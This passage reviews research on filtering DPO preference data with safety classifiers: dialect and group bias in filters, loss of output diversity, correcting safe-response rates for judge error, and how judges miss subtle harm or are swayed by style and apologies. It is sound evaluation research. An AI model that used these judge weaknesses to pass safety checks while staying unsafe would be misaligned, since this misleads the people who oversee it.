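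The divergence can also be low when filtering removes a rare topic completely. At an acceptance rate of 98.8%, the divergence is 0.012, even if the rejected 1.2% includes every response on that topic. The overall rate is an average of the rates for each group, weighted by size, so small groups hardly affect it. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are in a minority dialect. If the gate passes 30 of those and 9,850 of the other 9,900, the overall rate is 98.8%, but the gate has removed 70% of the dialect responses and only 0.5% of the rest. A developer would see this only by calculating acceptance rates separately for each group.

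### Uneven errors across dialects and groups

Recent audits have found gaps of this kind in real classifiers, but the audits used image prompts, online comments and web text rather than preference pairs.

The best-controlled comparison of dialects comes from safety filters for image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, so that each filter received the same request in different forms. One open-source filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. One prompt, for a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it, scored 0.07 for toxicity in the standard version and 0.69 in the African American English one.

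The researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals, measured by embeddings, as the dialect versions were. The typos did not reproduce the effect, so unfamiliar text in general wasn't the cause. Retraining the filter on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the penalty. The pattern varied between filters. NSFW-T treated Indian English like the standard and flagged harmless Jamaican English less often. OpenAI's moderation service instead caught fewer toxic prompts when they were in Jamaican or African American English.

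Filtering can also change which features of a dialect remain, which a count of the surviving dialect text would not show. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters for pretraining data, including language, quality and toxicity filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. In a separate comparison of C4, a large web corpus, with and without its blocked-word list, the list made every measured feature of the dialect rarer, but not equally. Omitting "is", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering and far less prominent after it.

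*Lost in Moderation* (2025), which audited five commercial moderation services in 2024, reports an extreme case of a service flagging harmless statements about a group of people. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of subtle hate speech, Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of harmless statements. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of which were harmless, so at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones were false positives. Perspective, another service, wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the toxic ones.

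*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that a developer might use as a gate, including later or current versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. It ran them on web sentences that mention people of different genders and origins. The table shows the share of sentences each classifier flagged.

| Classifier | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
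|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are high partly because the set contains only sentences that at least one pretraining filter had already flagged. They also aren't false positive rates, since some groups' sentences could contain more harmful material than others'. For Central America, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences and a simple list of sexual words flagged 99.3%, so many of them may have come from adult websites.

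Two annotators reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the three classifiers flagged. That suggests many false positives. However, the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and deciding to keep a sentence in a corpus isn't quite the same as calling it safe.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, separated the effect of the group from the effect of the wording by using 421 sentence templates and changing only the group named in each. They had four language models classify the sentences for hate speech. With the wording fixed, the gaps in false positives between groups largely vanished. The gaps in the full benchmark came mainly from reclaimed slurs, which its test sentences include for only some groups.

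This is good evidence that naming a group alone does not trigger these models. It is less reassuring about a gate, which filters text as people (or models) actually write it. If members of a group use reclaimed slurs among themselves, a classifier that reacts to the slurs will remove more of their speech, even if it doesn't react to the group's name.

A gap in the other direction remained after the control. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The models' explanations often described the hostility as personal dislike, and giving them a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. A gate built on such a model would let more hostility towards women into the chosen responses. So the same gate could both remove harmless text about a group and admit harmful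 text about it.

### How OpenAI corrected a skew in DALL·E 2's training images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an early and well-documented case of filtering changing a model's output. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data for DALL·E 2, its image generator. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't violate OpenAI's policy.

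OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, a related model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more images of men than of women, and the filtered model generated images of men almost exclusively. To look for the cause, OpenAI counted words in the image captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected both that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men and that the classifiers themselves were biased.

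The caption word counts imply that the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9%, which seems small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. The loss may have been concentrated in particular kinds of image, or the model may have amplified it, but the counts can't show which.

To correct the skew, OpenAI gave more weight to the kinds of image that the filters had removed disproportionately. Its toy example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving twice as many cats as dogs. Counting each remaining dog twice in the training loss restores the balance. In terms of the conditioning formula, each surviving item gets a weight proportional to $1/a(y)$, which cancels the filter's effect on the proportions.

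In practice nobody knows $a(y)$, so OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If it gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, because a powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rule instead of the broad categories they affect. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts.

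The same weights could multiply the DPO loss on each preference pair. But reweighting can't restore a kind of answer that the gate has removed completely. If only a fifth of eskrima answers pass, each remaining answer gets five times the weight, so training relies more heavily on the same few texts. The weights will also amplify any unsafe response that gets through in a category the gate has heavily thinned.

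For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. Correcting a filter's false positives has an advantage over reweighting because it restores images that the filter wrongly removed.

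### Diversity measured after selection

Few papers report how varied a preference dataset is before and after filtering. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, but its method, DMAPO, filters for quality rather than safety, so it shows what a very strict filter can do but not what a safety classifier does.

Mistral-7B-Instruct generated four responses to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model scored every response for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. A response entered the data as a good example if all three scores were at least 7 out of 10, and as a bad example if all three were at most 4, as long as the scores didn't vary too much. Only 1,871 of the 54,236 responses (3.45%) met these criteria.

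| Dataset | Responses | Clusters of meaning present | Distinct 2-grams | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 54,236 | 200 of 200 | 0.842 | 0.382 |
| Random subset | 1,871 | 187 of 200 | 0.827 | 0.401 |
| DMAPO | 1,871 | 184 of 200 | 0.811 | 0.414 |

The gate lost 16 clusters, but a random subset of the same size lost 13, so most of the loss came from having less data. The gate's own effect was small, though it was in the same direction on all three measures. Comparing the filtered set only with the full pool, and not with the random subset, would overstate that effect.

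The table also counts a cluster as present if it contains a single response, so the count can stay high while the shares become very uneven. The clusters span the whole dataset, so the count doesn't measure variety among the answers to one prompt. Yao and colleagues report that 614 prompts kept both a good and a bad example. This means that at most 1,257 prompts kept any responses, and at least nine in ten lost all four. Filtering preserved diversity across prompts but left little variety among the responses to each one.

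Mathematics may be one topic that suffered. After tuning, the model's score on the maths questions in MT-Bench, a general benchmark, fell from 6.45 to 5.70. Yao and colleagues suggest that the conciseness scores penalised long derivations. The filter may not have caused the fall, since ordinary DPO without it scored even lower, at 4.70.

A developer can also select for variety. In *DOG-DPO*, Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026) chose 30,000 of the 259,000 pairs in five safety datasets, aiming to cover as many different safety lessons as possible. They kept 11.6% of the pairs, almost the same share as the contrast rule kept in its two datasets.

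The method turns both responses in a pair into vectors and subtracts the rejected one from the chosen one. The difference is roughly the direction in which the pair pushes the model. Two pairs that push the same way are redundant. The method therefore adds pairs one at a time, favouring those that most increase the volume spanned by the selected set, with some extra credit for pairs with a strong signal. (Two arrows that point the same way span no area, while two at right angles span a lot.)

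The researchers then ran DPO on Llama-3.2-3B with different selections. Robustness here is 100% minus the average attack success rate on four benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Robustness | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 12.8% |
| 30,000 at random | 81.1% | 16.0% |
| 30,000 with the strongest signal | 96.1% | 15.6% |
| 30,000 chosen for coverage | 96.6% | 15.7% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 16.3% |

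Selecting for coverage clearly beat random selection and came close to using all the data. It beat choosing the strongest signals by only half a point at this size, but by 4.8 points with 10,000 pairs (95.6% against 90.8%). This may be because a small budget leaves less room for redundant pairs.

This variety is mostly across prompts, because the main directions in the data correspond to lessons such as refusing to help with fraud and refusing to plan violent crime. The researchers measured the tuned model's safety, over-refusal and general ability, but not its output diversity.

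### Repeated filtering of a model's own outputs

Developers often sample preference data from the model they are tuning. If they sample again from the tuned model and filter with the same classifier, a small skew in the data could grow with each round.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of this kind. A model produces several candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The user chooses at random, but candidates with a higher reward $r$ are more likely to win. With many candidates per choice, one round changes the model's distribution from $p_t$ to

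$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Setting $e^{r(y)}$ equal to $a(y)$ turns this into the conditioning formula for a gate. After $t$ rounds, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by $a(y)^t$ and rescaled. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process ends with the starting distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward.

If the chances of passing in the combat sports example stay the same in every round, the number of effective modes falls from 3.4 to 2.7 after one round, 1.8 after five and 1.5 after ten. Boxing eventually becomes the only answer because its chance of passing is 99% rather than 90%. Smaller differences take much longer to matter, so an answer that passes 98% of the time would need about 68 rounds to lose half its share relative to boxing.

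A real gate might do less damage for two reasons. With perfect labels, all the safe answers tie for the highest reward and keep their relative shares. And if the classifier always gives the same text the same label, a model that exactly reproduced the filtered data would generate only text that passes, so the second round would remove nothing. Losses recur only if the new model keeps producing wordings that the classifier blocks. That seems likely, since models generalise beyond the texts they train on, but the size of the effect has to be measured. The theory also assumes that each model learns the selected data exactly, but DPO is designed to increase the margin between two responses, not to reproduce the data.

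Adding fresh data limits the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues also study a loop in which every round mixes the selected outputs with data from a fixed reference distribution. Their update implies that if half the training data comes from the reference, every answer keeps at least half of its reference probability after any number of rounds. This protects eskrima only if the reference data hasn't been through the same filter.

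*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments that repeatedly retrained an image model on selected outputs, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The model generated more and more aeroplanes, the class favoured by the selection rule. Mixing in real images brought the classes closer to their real proportions, though a small amount wasn't enough when an adversary had manipulated the selection.

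Using more than one standard of selection may also help. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that chooses between two reward functions at random, using the first with probability $q$ and the second otherwise. The model settles on a mixture of the two rewards' top answers if these form separate regions, the starting model can produce both, and all other answers become less likely in every round. The more sharply each reward favours its own region, the closer the first region's share is to $q$. For example, if $q$ is 0.5 and each reward boosts the other's region by at most a tenth as much as its own, the first region ends up with between 44% and 56%.

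For a safety gate, this would mean alternating between classifiers with different policies. It could preserve harmless answers that one classifier tends to block and the other reliably passes. But the result covers only the two regions that the classifiers favour. If both classifiers tend to block answers about blades, answers about eskrima fall in neither region, and their share still shrinks towards zero.

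## How a safe-response rate is defined and what distorts it

Developers who tune a model on filtered pairs often report the outcome as a single number, the safe-response rate. They give the tuned model $n$ prompts, collect its responses, and run a classifier $C$ on each prompt $x_i$ with its response $y_i$. The rate is

$$q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{C(x_i,y_i)=\text{safe}\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the classifier labels the response safe and 0 otherwise. If 950 of 1,000 responses pass, $q$ is 95%.

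To interpret that 95%, a reader needs to know the prompts, the sampling temperature, the number of samples per prompt, the classifier and its threshold, and whether refusals and nonsense counted as safe. A cap on response length also matters, because a response cut off at 100 tokens may end before its harmful part.

The violation rate is $1-q$, the share of responses that the classifier labels unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) equals $1-q$ only if every prompt is a harmful request, the model answers each one once, and "unsafe" means the same as "harmful completion". Researchers who test attacks often make many attempts per request and count a success if the classifier flags any of the responses. The ASR can then be far above $1-q$ for the same model.

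The choice of prompts alone can greatly change the measured rate. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) measured how often a classifier rated a model's response as more unsafe than the dataset's chosen response, across six categories such as threats and insults. For DPO, the average over five models was 50.2% on the most unsafe tenth of the prompts and 3.5% on all of them.

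A safe-response rate needs an explicit rule for refusals and nonsense. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses a judge prompt that counts incoherent, repetitive, nonsensical or refusing answers as safe. This is defensible, since gibberish rarely helps anyone do harm, but training that reduced a model to nonsense would produce a score of 100%. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) avoids part of the problem by having its judge label every response separately for refusal and for operationally useful harmful content. The separate labels show when a rise in safety comes entirely from refusals.

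### Correcting the rate for classifier errors

Let $s$ be the true share of safe responses. Let $Se$ be the share of safe responses that the classifier recognises as safe, and $Sp$ the share of unsafe responses that it catches. (These are 1 minus the false positive rate and 1 minus the false negative rate.) The responses that pass are the safe ones it recognises plus the unsafe ones it misses:

$$q=Se\cdot s+(1-Sp)(1-s)$$

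Solving for $s$ gives

$$s=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation and credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

Suppose the reported safe-response rate $q$ is 95% and the classifier labels 98% of safe responses as safe ($Se$ = 98%). If it flags 80% of unsafe responses, the true safe-response rate is 96%. If it flags only 30%, the true rate is 89%, so 11% of responses are unsafe, more than twice the reported 5%.

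The uncorrected rate can therefore be too low or too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the two errors cancel exactly when the true rate is

$$\frac{1-Sp}{(1-Sp)+(1-Se)}$$

The observed safe-response rate matches the true rate when the classifier misses as many unsafe responses as it wrongly flags safe ones. In the example, this happens at a true rate of 91% for the better classifier and 97% for the worse one. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. A very safe model can therefore look slightly less safe than it is, because it produces so few unsafe responses that most of the classifier's errors are false alarms.

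In practice, researchers have to estimate $Se$ and $Sp$ from responses that people have labelled, and these estimates add uncertainty of their own. If people label $m_1$ safe and $m_0$ unsafe responses, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-s)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+s^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 test responses and 100 human labels of each kind.

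| Unsafe responses caught ($Sp$) | Corrected rate | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | ±4 points |
| 60% | 95% | ±5 points |
| 30% | 89% | ±11 points |

Without the correction, the margin on the observed 95% would be about ±1.4 points. This narrower margin accounts for sampling variation in the rate the classifier measures, but not for the classifier's errors.

In all three rows, more than two thirds of the variance comes from $Se$, even though its value (98%) seems high. Nearly all the responses are safe, so a small error in $Se$ applies to nearly all of them. Extra human labels would therefore reduce the variance most if they were spent on safe responses. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how to split the remaining labels.

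*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when $Se+Sp-1$ is small, which happens when the classifier is little better than chance. The correction can also give an impossible rate, above 100%, if the observed rate is higher than $Se$. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the formula to judges' accuracy in pairwise comparisons, and 30 of 35 corrected values came out above 100%. For 28 of those, the whole confidence interval was above 100%, so chance doesn't explain the result. The paper treats the corrected values as a sign that the calibration has failed and relies on the raw values.

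A measured violation rate of zero can't be corrected upwards without other evidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge for AI agents that handle transactions recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It concludes that a flag rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative about the true rate.

### Scoring a model with the classifier that filtered its data

The correction assumes that $Se$ and $Sp$ are the same for the tuned model's responses as for the responses that people labelled. Lee and colleagues argue that the correction stays unbiased when the test data and the labelled data have different distributions, which is true if only the proportion of safe responses changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the term "judge invariance" for the stronger requirement that the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next.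 A safety gate gives a specific reason to doubt that this requirement is met.

Under the safe-only, contrast and swap rules, every chosen response has passed the classifier, so the same classifier would give them a safe-response rate of 100% even if some were unsafe. DPO trains the model towards any unsafe responses that the classifier missed. The unsafe responses that the model still gives after tuning are likely to be the kinds that the classifier is bad at recognising.

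In an invented example, the classifier catches 90% of blatantly unsafe responses and 10% of subtly unsafe ones, and recognises 98% of safe ones as safe. Tuning on gated data removes most of the blatant responses but does not reduce the subtle ones.

| Among 1,000 responses | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 360 | 893 |
| Blatantly unsafe | 560 | 27 |
| Subtly unsafe | 80 | 80 |
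| Share of unsafe responses caught | 80% | 30% |
| Observed safe-response rate | 48% | 95% |
| True safe-response rate | 36% | 89% |

The classifier hasn't changed, but its catch rate has fallen from 80% to 30% because the mix of harmful responses is now harder to detect. If the developers reuse the old catch rate in the correction, they get 96%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 95%. They would be right that the model had become much safer, but wrong about how much harm remained and what type it was.

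This effect follows from how the gate selects data, but its size in real models has to be measured. One direct check is to have people label a random sample of the tuned model's responses that passed. In the example, 75 of the 950 passing responses are unsafe, so a sample of 200 would contain about 16 of them.

Badrinath and colleagues defend using one classifier for both training and evaluation. Their toxicity classifier supplies a reward during training instead of filtering the data, but their argument also applies to filtering. They say that using the same classifier is "a direct and clear way" to test whether training achieved its safety objective, and that other measures may not align with that objective. They're right for that purpose, because if the score doesn't improve even on the classifier used in training, something has gone wrong with the training. A good score shows that the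 model satisfies the classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the model's responses are safe.

Using a second classifier helps only if the two make different mistakes. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested classifiers from four architectural families that differed in size by up to about a hundred times. All of them did badly on the harmful-advice category, often labelling such text safe. The paper attributes this to the category's definition, because advice on how to commit an act can read like harmless advice or like the act itself. A developer who replaced one of these classifiers with another would probably miss much of the same text.

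### Evaluators that disagree about the same responses

Two evaluators can also disagree because they measure different things. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) give an example in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. They trained Llama-3-8B, a base model, on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and varied the responses to the harmful ones. One version used fixed refusal sentences, another used an instruct model's original responses, and a third used NEST, their method for writing refusals that explain what is wrong with the request. The model was trained to imitate these responses, without preference pairs.

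Each version, and the base model, then answered the 520 harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench. The researchers kept the responses fixed and scored them in several ways. Llama Guard 3 labelled each response safe or unsafe. GPT-4o applied the StrongREJECT rubric, which records whether the response refuses ($f=1$ if so) and grades how convincing ($c$) and how specific ($d$) it is from 1 to 5. The harm score is

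$$\frac{(1-f)(c+d-2)}{8}$$

so a refusal scores 0 and a fully convincing, specific answer scores 1. GPT-4o also applied a separate rubric for actionable content, meaning harmful detail that someone could use.

| Training for harmful requests | Unsafe (Llama Guard) | Harm score (StrongREJECT) | Actionable content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 92.5% | 0.261 | 27.5% |
| Fixed refusals | 44.6% | 0.290 | 23.5% |
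| Instruct model's responses | 37.5% | 0.260 | 21.9% |
| NEST | 35.6% | 0.230 | 20.8% |

Training on fixed refusals more than halved the share of responses that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, but slightly raised the StrongREJECT score. A developer who reported only one of these measures would claim either a large improvement or none, depending on which they chose.

Part of the explanation is that the base model seems to have been bad at providing the harmful help that users asked for. Under the rubric for actionable content, 224 of its 520 responses counted as refusals, a label that includes deflecting or simply not providing what the user asked for. Llama Guard flagged 481 of the 520 as unsafe, so at least 185 responses were both flagged as unsafe and counted as refusals under the rubric.

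Training on fixed refusals raised the number of refusals to 315, but the share of the remaining responses that had actionable content also rose, from about 48% to 60%. The model may have learned to give more usable detail from the 9,000 harmless instructions, which taught it to follow requests. This explanation is tentative because the share barely changed at a stricter cut-off for actionable detail. The table also has no error bars, and chance could account for some of the small rise in the harm score.

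NEST had the best result in every column, so the choice of evaluator didn't change the winner here, but it did change whether fixed refusals looked like a large gain or a slight loss. Llama Guard classifies whether a response violates a policy, while StrongREJECT scores how well it fulfils a harmful request. Either measure can be appropriate, so a safe-response rate should come with the classifier's name and its definition of unsafe.

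### How reliable safety judges are

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human ones, and the agreement is often high. *When Safety Speaks a Language* used the majority vote of three language models as its judge and found about 94% agreement with people, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. *Single Canonical Prompts* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and compared its labels with those of a person who labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.92 for unsafe content in English and 0.82 in Chinese.

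For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four open models with requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours, and collected human labels for 6,642 responses. They then tested four judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset in which half the responses were harmful. Overall accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help much, because the judges' scores hardly separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

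These results conflict less than they seem to. *Coin Flip* collected human labels only for responses that another judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had already flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and left mostly hard cases. People rated 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) as harmful. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges raise false alarms on the output of attacks, making a model look less safe than it is. It is weaker evidence about how much harm judges miss.

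For a model tuned on gated data, the judge's performance on hard cases matters more than its average performance. If tuning has removed the blatant failures, high agreement on ordinary responses no longer shows how well the judge performs on the harder cases that remain.

The errors also don't cancel when researchers use one judge to compare two models. In the *Coin Flip* data, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% accurate on those of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Pooling judges didn't fix this either, because they tended to be wrong about the same responses. For three of the four judges, accuracy fell to between 17% and 30% on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed near the usual 50% to 60%.

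Style is another source of error, and preference tuning often changes it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the output could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 0.24. Without making any response safer, a shift of that size would raise the safe-response rate by 2.4 points if 10% of a model's responses are unsafe, and by 7.2 points if 30% are.

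Apologies seem to have a particularly strong effect on judge models. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges and found that apologetic wording could skew their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently more robust. Combining several judges helped, but even the best combinations remained sensitive to wording. These judges chose which of two sources was safer, so the figure doesn't translate directly into an error in a safe-response rate. It's still a reason for caution when comparing the rates of two models if only one has learned to apologise.

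### Repeated sampling

A rate based on one response per prompt doesn't determine how often a user who asks repeatedly will get an unsafe answer. Suppose 3% of responses are unsafe. If every prompt carries the same 3% risk and each response is independent, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in ten tries is

$$1-0.97^{10}\approx 26\%$$

If the model always answers unsafely on 3% of prompts and never on the others, the share of prompts that produce at least one unsafe answer stays at 3% however many times each prompt is tried. In general, if prompt $i$ has probability $p_i$ of an unsafe answer on each try, the share after $k$ tries is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over all prompts. For a given average risk, this share is highest when every prompt has the same risk.

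| How the risk is spread | One try | Ten tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% risk on every prompt | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 30% risk on a tenth of prompts | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Certain on 3% of prompts | 3% | 3% | 3% |

All three models have a safe-response rate of 97%. Only repeated samples of each prompt can distinguish them.

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time has a risk close to 0 or 1 on each prompt, as in the bottom row. Tuning that narrows a model's output could therefore reduce the risk of at least one unsafe response in ten tries from 26% towards 3% while the safe-response rate stays at 97%. Restoring diversity could do the reverse. These effects are calculated, not observed in an experiment. The narrow model also isn't better in every way, since it would fail every time on some prompts. A comparison of safety before and after a change in diversity should include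 several samples per prompt.

The classifier's false alarms also add up with repeated sampling. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and its errors are independent, a set of ten safe responses has an 18% chance of containing at least one flag, and a set of 100 has an 87% chance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this problem in an attack called Best-of-N, which randomly changes a request and can try up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful). They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

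### Sampling error and weak categories

Even with a perfect classifier, a safe-response rate would have sampling error. The approximate 95% margin of error for a rate $q$ measured on $n$ prompts is $1.96\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. When 95% of responses are safe, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 200 prompts and 1.4 points with 1,000. A one-point difference between two models on a few hundred prompts is therefore weak evidence, though testing both on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise.

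The formula does not work at 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. If none of $n$ independent responses is unsafe, the upper 95% limit on the unsafe rate is about $3/n$. SafeDPO's perfect score on the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest is therefore compatible with an unsafe rate of up to 1.5%, before allowing for mistakes by the judge.

Ten responses to each of 100 prompts give a less precise safe-response rate than one response to each of 1,000 prompts. If the model always gives the same response to a prompt, nine of the ten add no information, and the effective sample size is 100. A less diverse model therefore gives a less precise rate for the same number of responses.

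Like an overall acceptance rate, a safe-response rate can be high even when the rate for one group is low. Suppose a test has ten equally large categories of harm, and a model responds safely 99% of the time in nine of them and 59% of the time in the tenth. Its overall rate is 95%. If the test has 1,000 prompts, each category has only 100, so the 59% has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points.

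Real models have gaps like this. In *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of safety and security, the average gap between a model's best and worst categories in the safety alignment tests was 16.8 points. Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one test and below 70 in three others.

In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) trace such gaps partly to preference tuning. Most methods reduce safety to one number and apply it the same way to every pair. According to the paper, this produces a model that "looks safe on average" but remains relatively unsafe in a minority of categories. SafeDPO's margin, for example, is the same for every kind of harm. Cat-DPO gives each category its own margin, which tightens while the model still produces unsafe responses there and relaxes once it improves. In tests on two models, this raised overall helpfulness and harmlessness and narrowed the gap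 between the best and worst categories.

Category rates can still mislead, because they count every unsafe response equally, however much usable harmful detail it contains. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested models on adversarial questions in Chinese. Of seven categories, illegal activities had the lowest rate of unsafe responses, at 18.3%, but the highest rate of highly actionable violations, at 13.3%.

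The judge's accuracy can also vary by category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six language models as judges on about 350 prompts in six languages. The judges were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance. If a model scores 99% on financial advice and 90% on violence, the gap may come from the judge's errors, and correcting for them would require separate estimates of $Se$ and $Sp$ for each category.

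## How preference tuning itself narrows outputs and can reduce safety

Preference tuning can reduce a model's variety and safety on its own, even if the filter removed nothing important from the data. The fair baseline for a run on filtered pairs is therefore the same run on unfiltered pairs. How much variety or safety is lost depends on who wrote the responses, what criteria determined the preferred response, and how the model was trained beforehand.

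### Why the objective favours a few answers

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "boxing" or "judo", and 60% of labellers prefer boxing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two rewards then differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$. Putting this difference into the formula for the ideal policy gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{boxing})}{\pi(\text{judo})}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, the tuned model would reproduce the labellers' 60/40 split. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the exponent is 10 and boxing's share rises to 98%.

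| Labellers who prefer boxing | Boxing's share at $\beta=1$ | Boxing's share at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

In this example, judo nearly disappears because slightly fewer people prefer it, even though nobody thinks it is a bad answer. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves more generally that when groups of people disagree, reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO both amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. In practice, training often stops well short of the ideal policy, so the effect should be smaller.

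The paper traces the amplification to the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The penalty is $\beta$ times a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]-H(\pi)$$

The KL penalty has two parts, both weighted by $\beta$. One discourages text that has a low probability under the reference model, and the other encourages variety by rewarding high entropy. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model move further from the reference therefore also weakens the incentive for variety.

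The paper's alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate weights. If the entropy has weight $\alpha$, the ideal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ makes small differences in reward matter less, but it also flattens the reference distribution, which makes both good but unusual answers and broken text more likely.

With no penalty, the policy with the highest average reward gives only top-scoring answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes the penalty as only counteracting the narrowing that reward maximisation itself causes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Image generators have the same problem, and *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) shows that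 lowering $\beta$ turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

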